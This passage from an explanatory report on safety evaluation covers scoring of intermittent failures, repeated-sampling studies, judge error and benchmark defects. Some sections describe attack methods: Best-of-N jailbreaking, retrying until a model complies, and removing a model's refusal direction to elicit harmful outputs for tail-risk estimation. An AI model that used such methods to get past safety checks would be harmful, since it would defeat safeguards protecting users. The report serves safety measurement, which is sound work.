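The rate of medical omissions stays the same because the test already had the right share of medical prompts. False claims rise from one failure per 100 uses to ten, which makes them about four times as common as the medical omissions. This reverses the order based on the pass rate, and the developer has not yet judged how severe either failure is.

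The deletion still ranks last on exposure, but its estimated range is wide because the developer saw only one attempt. To cause more expected harm than the false claims, one deletion would have to be at least 1,000 times as harmful as one agreement with a false claim. If the true failure rate is 3%, it would have to be about 33,000 times as harmful.

These ratios are easier to judge in money. If agreeing with a false claim costs the user an average of $1 in confusion, a deletion would have to cost between $1,000 and $33,000. Losing a company's only backup could easily cost more than that, but only if the company later loses the original files too. If the false claims include dangerous beliefs about medicines, $1 is much too low and the comparison could go the other way.

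The developer may not need to settle this. Blocking unconfirmed deletions takes an afternoon, so it could come first even at the low end of the estimate. Fixing the false claims would take longer, and that work could start the next morning. The choice would be hard if preventing deletions also took months, because the order would then depend on estimates that nobody in the example has.

Severity also varies within a group. The 24 medical omissions are logged as minor, and most of them may be. But if one answer left out a warning that two common medicines are dangerous together, that failure should be fixed before the other 23. Averaging severity over the group would hide that failure, just as averaging over the whole test hides the deletion.

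### Arbitrary scales, unknown exposure and vivid cases

The choice of severity weights alone can decide which failures are fixed first. The benchmark on teenagers' mental health uses a clinical scale with four levels, which experts converted to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. If a model had 100 failures at the second-lowest level and five at the highest, the milder failures would add up to 10 and the severe ones to 5, so the milder ones would come first. If the experts had chosen 0.01 instead of 0.1, the milder failures would add up to 1 and the severe ones would come first. Both sets of weights put the levels in the same order, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that either is correct.

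Multiplying ranks is worse. If a developer scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiplies the scores, a catastrophic failure that almost never happens gets a 4, and so does a negligible one that happens constantly. The product doesn't measure risk, because it treats a catastrophe as only four times as bad as a nuisance, and the ranks give the order of severity without giving the size of the differences.

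People also disagree about how harmful a given output is. According to the review of 210 benchmarks, demographic groups can differ systematically in how they rate the same scenario, and these disagreements help show whose values a benchmark reflects. A developer can publish its severity weights and check whether other reasonable weights would change the order of repairs. If the same failure comes first under all of them, the arbitrary choice of weights doesn't matter much.

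Exposure is often just as uncertain for the most serious failures. A company can count how many of its users ask about medicines, but it may have no record of how often an agent is one step away from deleting something important. New products also create situations that past logs don't contain. Very small failure probabilities are also hard to estimate, and multiplying a tiny, uncertain rate by a huge, uncertain harm can give almost any answer.

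Exposure can change when somebody wants the system to fail. Requests for help with a serious crime may be extremely rare today, but if word spreads that a particular model will help, the people who want that help will come to it. For failures of this kind, low past prevalence is a poor reason for delaying a fix, and the case for putting severity first is stronger than the formula suggests.

Defenders of pass rates point out that vivid cases can also draw attention away from duller failures that do more harm in total. The AISI incident could also mislead a developer about what to fix. The institute asks readers to interpret it with caution, because it had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled filters that public users can't disable. In some runs, an error in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by the intended route. The evaluation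 therefore needed fixing too, but a developer who reacted only to the story might have changed only the model.

Defining severity levels before anyone reads the transcripts offers some protection, because a shocking case then has to meet the same written criteria as a dull one. It doesn't help with serious failures that nobody has seen or imagined. AISI found that past incidents are valuable for designing new tests, but according to Help Net Security, AISI considers detecting failures that no earlier model has shown an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

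## Whether majority and average scores hide intermittent failures

A developer can only rate the severity of a failure that is logged, and the scoring rule can keep a failure out of the log. If an agent deletes a backup in one of five attempts at the same task, a majority rule records a pass. An average score reflects the deletion, but combines it with the results of every other prompt.

### How each rule treats a prompt that sometimes fails

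Suppose a model fails on a prompt with probability p, and an evaluator collects n independent outputs. The probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The three scoring rules work as follows.

- Under averaging, the expected score is 1 − p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).
- Under a majority rule with an odd n, the prompt passes with probability Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to (n − 1)/2.
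- Under at-least-one-failure scoring, the prompt fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure probability | Majority of 5 passes it | Majority of 25 passes it | At least one failure in 5 | At least one failure in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 99% | over 99.9% | 41% | 93% |
| 30% | 84% | 98% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 59% | 69% | 95% | over 99.9% |
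| 60% | 32% | 15% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each output has a 30% chance of failing, a prompt passes by majority 84% of the time with five outputs and 98% of the time with 25. More sampling makes the majority rule more likely to miss the failure, because the share of failing outputs settles near 30% and a prompt passes whenever that share is below half. Sampling 25 outputs gives a more reliable test of whether the prompt fails less than half the time, but a prompt that fails 300 times in 1,000 uses still counts as a pass.

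Unlike a majority rule, averaging counts every failure, but an average over many prompts doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose one assistant always fails on 40 of 1,000 prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 4% of the time on each prompt. Both have an average pass rate of 96%. With 25 outputs per prompt, the first assistant fails at least once on 4% of the prompts and the second on about 64%. A majority rule would give the first assistant 96% and the second almost exactly 100%, although users would encounter failures equally often with either.

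### Failures that appear only with more outputs

Real models show a similar pattern. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares 5 outputs per prompt with 150 on AIR-Bench, a benchmark that sorts harmful requests into risk categories from regulations and company policies. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave unsafe outputs 7.50% of the time with 5 and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe output roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Google's Gemma 3n E4B, the rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

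The average was accurate from the start, and the extra outputs mainly revealed which other prompts could fail. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five times in a row, but a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150 outputs. Some of the new failures may be judge errors. A judge that wrongly fails one good output in 1,000 would flag about 14% of prompts whose outputs are all good at least once in 150 outputs.

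Sampling all 5,694 prompts 150 times takes more than 850,000 outputs per model. To reduce that number, the researchers trained a predictor to estimate from a prompt's text whether it would fail later, and tested it on prompts left out of the training data. Among Qwen's prompts that had passed five times, 41% of the tenth ranked riskiest later failed, compared with 16% of the whole group. For Gemma the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. A developer could therefore use most of the repeats on the riskiest prompts. The result also suggests that intermittent failures have something in common, as advocates of repair by group would expect.

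### A reference label that is itself a majority

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, asked how often a single output misrepresents a model. He gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the word choice is, and a seed is the number that starts the random choices. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 outputs as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

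Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Some labels changed only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share across models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. For Llama, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. In an exploratory analysis, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of their 20 outputs agreed, compared with none of 15 self-harm requests. The categories are rough because they came from keyword matching after the fact. They still give a developer somewhere to start, because a model that keeps changing its answer on copyright may have had unclear training about what to refuse.

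In the study's best-known result, one output from Llama agreed with the "ground truth" 92.5% of the time, three outputs 95.1%, and ten 97.8%. Larsen recommends one output at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures, but in his conclusion he gives a general minimum of three.

But the study's ground truth is the majority label of the same 20 outputs. If the model refuses a request 14 times and complies six times, the ground truth is "refusal", and the study counts a single output that complies as a misclassification, even though that output is the useful one for finding failures to fix.

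The recommended three outputs don't solve this problem. For the request with six compliant outputs in 20, three randomly chosen outputs will be mostly refusals 80% of the time. The study would score each of those cases as a success, even though the model complies with the request 30% of the time. If just one of the 20 outputs complies, three randomly chosen outputs will include it only 15% of the time. The agreement figures therefore show how many outputs an evaluator needs to learn a model's usual response, but finding occasional compliance requires more outputs.

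Larsen reports 454 combinations of prompt and model in which at least one of the 20 outputs complied fully. A user who kept asking would expect to get a compliant answer on about the second try for the median combination, and within five tries for 69% of the combinations. A majority rule can pass such a prompt even though a user would need only a few tries to get a compliant answer.

### Stress tests with 100 outputs per prompt

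In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers expose components to heat or vibration to reveal hidden weaknesses sooner. The equivalent for a language model is to repeat the same prompt many times and vary the sampling temperature. In a first experiment, Gemma 3n E4B had failure rates of 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.

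The main experiment used 90 AIR-Bench prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by collecting three outputs per prompt at temperature 0. He then collected 100 outputs per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. With three outputs per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time.

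Broadwater concludes that ordinary benchmarks can obscure large differences in reliability, but the number of outputs can't explain the gap between the scores in the three-output test and the longer one. Taking more outputs makes an average steadier without pushing it up or down, as the AIR-Bench results for Qwen show. Broadwater scores a safe output as 1, one that fails to refuse clearly as 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one as 0. In the longer test, 80.5% of Gemma's outputs were safe and 14.1% failed to refuse clearly, which gives a score of about 0.88. Gemma scored 0.978 in the three-output test. Chance would typically move that score by less than 0.02, which suggests that something else differed between the two tests.

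The comparison also depends on the definition of failure. When only harmful outputs counted, Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Adding outputs without a clear refusal raised the ratio to 11, and adding incoherent outputs lowered it to 2.5, because GPT-OSS-20B produced more of those. These three kinds of failure probably need different fixes.

A second paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), appears to describe the same study rather than an independent replication. Its figures from the first experiment are identical, although it gives the number of prompts as about 225. It reports that 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures in three outputs. Three passes are weak evidence that any one prompt is safe, because they are compatible with a failure probability as high as 63%, at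 95% confidence. The paper also reports that estimates for most prompts became stable after 20 to 50 outputs. That many outputs may be enough to measure a failure that happens 10% of the time, but not one that happens once in 1,000 outputs.

### Confidence limits for rare failures

If a prompt produces no failures in n outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n for large n. A prompt with no failures in 1,000 outputs could therefore still fail about 0.3% of the time. If a million users each sent that prompt once, there could be about 3,000 failures.

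One failure in 1,000 outputs is compatible with an even wider range in relative terms. The lower limit is the value of p at which one or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which one failure or none would have that probability:

- 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives about 0.003%.
- (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1000p(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ = 0.025 gives about 0.56%.

The upper limit of this range, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is about 220 times the lower one. If a developer ranks repairs by expected harm, that difference could easily move a failure from the top of the list to the bottom. Ten failures in 10,000 outputs give the same observed rate of 0.1% with a much narrower range, from about 0.05% to 0.18%, but few developers can afford to generate 10,000 outputs for every prompt.

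In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. The table compares these outputs with a single output at temperature 0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one output | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
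| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B look equally safe when judged on one output, but clearly differ after 10,000 outputs. The results for Llama 3.2 1B also show that, with enough outputs, nearly every prompt fails under at-least-one-failure scoring, so the score no longer helps a developer choose between prompts.

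### Estimating a rare failure from an unsafe copy

A failure that happens once in 10,000 outputs has a 95% chance of not appearing in a sample of 500. Angell and colleagues claim they can estimate rates this low from 500 samples by using importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that fails much more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

To make the copy, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusal, which they partly remove while the copy generates text. They also adjust how much they blend the copy's word choices with the original's, and how early in the answer the original takes over. They search on 10% of the requests for the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

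They then sample k outputs from the copy, and a judge sets h to 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The estimate of the original model's failure probability is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the chance that the original model would write output xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the chance that the copy would. Suppose 200 of the copy's 500 outputs are harmful, and the original is 4,000 times less likely to write each of those 200. The original's estimated rate of harmful outputs is then (200/500) × (1/4,000), or one in 10,000. In practice the ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) differs from output to output.

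The estimate is correct on average but can be unstable. If the original has a way of failing that the copy rarely produces, most sets of 500 samples won't include it, and the occasional set that does may give an estimate that is much too high. A copy that fails more often isn't necessarily better, because it may resemble the original less.

In tests on the five models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary outputs while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The agreement is hardest to judge for the rarest failures, because one failure in 10,000 outputs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful output among the 10,000, and a request that fails once in 10,000 times on average has a 37% chance of being left out. The claim about 500 samples is therefore plausible but not closely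 tested.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on commercial models. The tests covered only single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason at length before they answer. A judge's mistakes matter more when real failures are rare. If the judge wrongly labels one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful, false alarms will outnumber real failures that happen once in 10,000 outputs.

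Angell and colleagues also used the method to test how much a failure probability depends on wording. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. They estimated that Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries. For the rewrite with the highest estimate of the 25, which asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently", the estimate was 19%. Choosing the highest estimate exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but the example shows that a developer who measures one wording very precisely may still know little about how often the model fails on the same question in other words.

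### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Users will send many more prompts than a test contains, so a developer who knows the failure probability of every test prompt still doesn't know how bad the worst user prompts will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate floods larger than any on record.

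The researchers measure a failure probability p for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. They then extend the line to make a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test.

On this model, −ln p for the worst query falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries fails 0.1% of the time (−ln p = 6.9) and the worst of 1,000 fails 1% of the time (−ln p = 4.6), the factor is two-thirds. The forecast failure probability is then about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries (−ln p = 3.1) and about 13% for the worst of 100,000.

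Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low could release an unsafe model.

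The average error was a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some very bad misses probably raised the average. The researchers acknowledge that a forecast based on ten queries is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling, so they missed answers that gave the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

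The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the test. That assumption is wrong when an attacker learns from failed attempts or when people use a new product in unexpected ways. A developer can use a forecast to see that a serious failure is likely at a certain scale, but still needs to look at the queries that came closest to failing to repair it.

### When a majority is the right score

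Majority scoring is reasonable for measuring typical behaviour. A company that wants to know whether an assistant usually answers in the customer's language doesn't need to find the one reply in 20 that is in English. Majority scoring also suits a product that takes a vote itself. If a content filter checks each post five times and acts on the majority verdict, one or two wrong verdicts don't change the outcome, so the majority score measures what the product does.

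Majority scoring also reduces the effect of random judge errors. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of good outputs. If a prompt's five outputs are all good, at-least-one-failure scoring would still fail the prompt 23% of the time, compared with about 0.1% under a majority rule. Larsen found this kind of noise when Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer five times to 154 prompts. The judge labeled the identical answers differently for nine of those prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only one of 643 prompts.

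But an evaluator can reduce judge noise without hiding the model's failures by judging each output three times and taking the majority verdict. This would cut the error per output from 5% to 0.7%, if the errors are independent. If the evaluator then checks whether any of the five outputs failed, a prompt with no bad outputs would be wrongly failed about 4% of the time instead of 23%. Taking a majority across different outputs instead would reduce judge noise too, but it would also hide real differences in what the system did.

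### Choosing a score for each decision

| Decision | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How many failures to expect in use | Average failure rate, weighted by exposure |
| What the system usually does, or what a product that takes a vote will do | Majority |
| Whether someone who keeps trying could cause a serious failure | At least one failure, in as many tries as that person is likely to make |
| Which prompts to investigate and repair | Each prompt's own failure rate, with its confidence limits |

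When choosing what to fix, the developer should keep the separate results for each prompt, because any of the combined scores can hide whether a prompt fails every time or only sometimes. In the invented evaluation, the assistant failed on ten of the 20 false-claim prompts, with one output for each. Perhaps ten of the prompts always fail and the other ten never do, or perhaps all 20 fail half the time. In both cases, the expected average is 50% and a majority rule would count about ten prompts as failures.

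Sampling five outputs per prompt would show whether ten of the 20 prompts always fail or every prompt fails about half the time. If ten always fail and the rest always pass, all five outputs for any given prompt would get the same verdict. That would suggest that the group is too broad and that the ten failing prompts share something more specific, such as a user who mentions a relevant job. If every prompt fails about half the time, about 19 of the 20 would produce a mixture of passes and failures. That would suggest that the assistant is unreliable whenever a user states something false, and that the fix should cover the whole group.

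Repeated outputs matter just as much after the repair. A prompt that fails 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing its next test even if the developer has changed nothing. The developer needs nine passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is now below 30%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

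## Whether recorded failures and failure groups are real

Most of the calculations about repeated outputs treated the judge's verdicts as correct, and so does a developer who fixes whatever is in the log. In the invented evaluation, five of the 40 recorded failures were good outputs that the judge wrongly marked as failures. That share of false alarms is tolerable, but it grows as a system improves, and false alarms can form groups that look just like groups of real failures.

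### When most flagged outputs are fine

Suppose 0.5% of an assistant's outputs truly fail. A judge catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good outputs. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged output is a real failure:

(0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.31

In 10,000 outputs there are 50 real failures, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 good outputs. The developer gets a list of about 145 cases, and only 31% of them are failures. False alarms outnumber real failures on the list because good outputs outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1. The judge classifies about 99% of all outputs correctly, so a check of its overall accuracy would not reveal this problem.

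The same judge does worse as the assistant gets better.

| True failure rate | Failure rate according to the judge | Share of flagged outputs that truly fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.45% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 1.45% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |

Real failures become 50 times rarer between the third row and the last, but the reported rate falls by less than a third. A developer watching that rate would think progress had stalled. If the developer then trained the assistant on the flagged cases, nearly all of the training would push it away from good answers.

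Pinterest, the image-sharing company, faces this problem every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks the company's rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false, so the team tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. When the measured rate jumps, the team labels the same sample again and sends the detections that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

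Those experts usually find that a false alarm is borderline rather than plainly harmless. False alarms in many safety tests may be borderline too. A borderline answer can be worth improving, but it shouldn't be counted as a rule violation, and it probably needs a different fix.

### Correcting the rate without finding the failures

If r is the share of failures that the judge catches and f is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, the true rate can be recovered from the measured one:

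true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) recovers the true failure rate of 0.5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same reasoning to release thresholds. To keep the true failure rate below 0.5% with this judge, a developer would need to require a measured rate below about 1.45%.

Both calculations need good estimates of r and f, which come from human-labelled outputs. Suppose people check 500 good outputs and find that the judge wrongly flagged five. The 95% interval for f then runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected failure rate is about 1.3% if f is at the low end of that interval and negative if f is at the high end. Correcting a very low failure rate therefore takes a large human-labelled sample, which few evaluators seem to collect. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines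 treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as prompting the judge in several ways.

Even with a perfect correction to the total, the developer would know that about 45 of the 145 flagged outputs are real failures but wouldn't know which ones.

Judges can also miss real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that a judge checking conversations with agents that handle transactions catches only about 18–22% of defect patterns. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on how many of its flags are false. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so the true rate can't be calculated from its flags. A developer whose judge flags nothing needs people to read some of the conversations it passed.

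A judge's error rates also change with the outputs being judged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,442 human-verified labels on outputs from attacked models. The judges had agreed well with people on standard test sets, but on these outputs they did only slightly better than chance on average and greatly overstated how often attacks succeeded. One reason is that attacks can produce garbled outputs unlike those used to train and check the judges.

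The study found that false alarms especially inflate the measured success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that keeps trying random variations of a prompt. Each extra try gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless output by mistake.

### When two failure rates can be compared

Developers compare failure rates to decide which of two models is safer or whether a repair worked. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

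Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that breaks the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another on the same model. The researchers had generated 392 outputs per request and picked the most promising one for the first method, but judged only one output per request for the second. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. At least one output succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although with a different judge.

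The second condition fails if the prompts don't test what they are supposed to test. The same 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one is for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. A developer who trained the model to refuse all ten would mostly be teaching it to refuse requests that don't clearly break the policy.

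The judge's error rates can also differ between systems. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs, yet one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good outputs, against 90% and 30% for the second. Checking only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

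A repair may change how a model writes, which can change how often a judge misclassifies its responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful compliance. If a developer trained that model to refuse in more conventional words, its measured failure rate would fall even if it had become no safer. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system, and the same advice applies to one system before and after a repair.

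Judging errors can also shrink a real difference between models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With this judge, a model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%. The gap between them would shrink from 45 points to 27.

### How a test's defects reach the repair list

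Parts of a test other than the judge can also go wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by running ten language models on them. The benchmarks contain 48,662 questions, mostly about security knowledge and analysis. The researchers identified 15 problems with a benchmark's procedure that could change a score without any change in the model's ability. They checked each benchmark for all 15 problems and found 34 cases out of a possible 120. Every benchmark had at least two of the problems, and one had eight.

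Some of the effects were enormous:

- One benchmark told models to stop writing at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts with a passage of reasoning, so it stopped before reaching an answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.
- Another benchmark allowed answers of five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because the scoring program found matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 it scored 81.4%.
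- A third benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%.

These are capability tests. Nobody has run the same audit on safety benchmarks, which depend on the same kinds of settings. Berriche and colleagues think similar mechanical problems may occur in other fields, but they did not test this.

A developer who trusted the GPT-5.4 log would try to fix the model's cybersecurity knowledge first, when the actual fix is to change the test's token limit. Sorting the failures into groups could make this mistake more convincing. Real failures tend to have many causes, but a token limit can produce thousands of near-identical outputs, which a clustering program would probably return as the largest and neatest group in the log. The group would be real, since one change would fix every failure in it, but the fault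 would be in the test. The 453 Python exercises in the FailureScope data that four leading models all failed may well be such a group.

Errors in the answer key also produce false failures. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions as suspicious because the key disagreed with a majority of models. An automated checker looked up 998 of them, confirming an error in the key for 238 (23.8%) and clearing the key for 653. Because these questions were already under suspicion, the 23.8% does not estimate the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole. But it suggests that when most models "fail" a question, developers should check the answer before retraining a model.

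### What people conclude from a group

When a method returns a group of 20 real failures, someone still has to describe what they have in common, and a wrong description can lead to the wrong repair. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether such descriptions are correct.

The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and collected 60 groups of photographs on which it did badly. *Domino*, the method described earlier, and PlaneSpot, a similar method, each supplied 20 groups. The other 20 were random samples of the model's errors, as a baseline. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at up to 20 photographs, described a type of photograph on which the model seemed to do badly, and marked the photographs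 that fitted their description. Three students saw each group, which produced 180 descriptions.

The researchers then searched for more photographs that matched each description. For 136 descriptions, they found at least 15 photographs, which was enough for a test. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

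| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| *Domino* | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between *Domino* and the random errors was statistically significant. *Domino* helped, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on its output were still wrong.

Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. Among those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. Suppose a model misses the train in 25 of 500 snowy photographs, no more often than in other weather. A method that collects errors might return 20 of those 25. People who saw only those 20 would conclude that the model can't cope with snow, because they wouldn't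 see the 475 snowy photographs that it got right.

All three students, looking at the same photographs, gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two methods, and all three disagreed for 30%. If a developer asks one engineer to name a group, that name may therefore lead to a repair that a colleague would not have chosen.

The study is small, and its model and methods are old. Language models now write many of the descriptions, and they can read far more than 20 cases. But they can make the same mistake if they see only failures.

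### Recovering failure patterns that are already known

The newer *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested automated descriptions against labels that people had already given to questions by topic or skill. The questions included 4,900 maths problems labelled with 49 school standards. Each labelled group was described by its coverage, which is its share of all the model's errors, and its error ratio, which is its number of wrong answers divided by its number of right ones. In the invented evaluation, the medical prompts have a coverage of 60% but an error ratio of only 0.04 (24 to 576). The false-claim prompts have a coverage of 25% and an error ratio of 1.

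The researchers counted a group as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, which contained 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2%.

Four methods were then tested on how well they could describe the patterns without the labels. The simplest was to give GPT-4o all the failed questions and ask what they had in common. Another, IntegrAI, grouped questions by their embeddings and used a language model to describe each group. A judge model scored how well the best description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

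The simple method scored between 2.9 and 4.5 on seven combinations of model and dataset, averaging about 3.6. Its descriptions were often recognisable but incomplete. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even in a version that was also given the models' reasoning. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions scoring 3 often omit something important and can mislead. The judge model's scores agreed closely with a person's, but the researchers checked this only for the simple method.

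These scores measure only whether a method found the known patterns. A method could add ten false patterns to its list without lowering its score, so the study doesn't show how much of a developer's repair list would be wrong.

The team also taught 20 people descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them became better at predicting when it would fail. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. They seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. A developer could make the same mistake when deciding how broadly to apply a repair.

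### One failure with several labels

Many methods sort failures by what went wrong, and the share of failures assigned to each type can depend more on the sorting procedure than on the model. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure a failure he called Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. He gave maths word problems in 11 languages to 12 models, which produced 2,316 graded answers and 1,546 failures. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of each type of failure, and a program then gave each failure a single label. Collapse was the most common label for every model.

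But 50.1% of the failures showed evidence of more than one type. Nearly all of these combined Collapse with Reasoning Drift, in which a later step goes wrong after a correct start. The program tested for Collapse first, so it labeled these failures Collapse. When Beesetty tested for Drift first, Drift became the most common type for 11 of the 12 models. Across all possible orders, Collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

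A developer who fixed the largest group first would therefore have chosen a different fix depending on the order of two lines of code. ErrorMap, described earlier, may have a similar problem because it also gives each failure only one label, based on its first major error.

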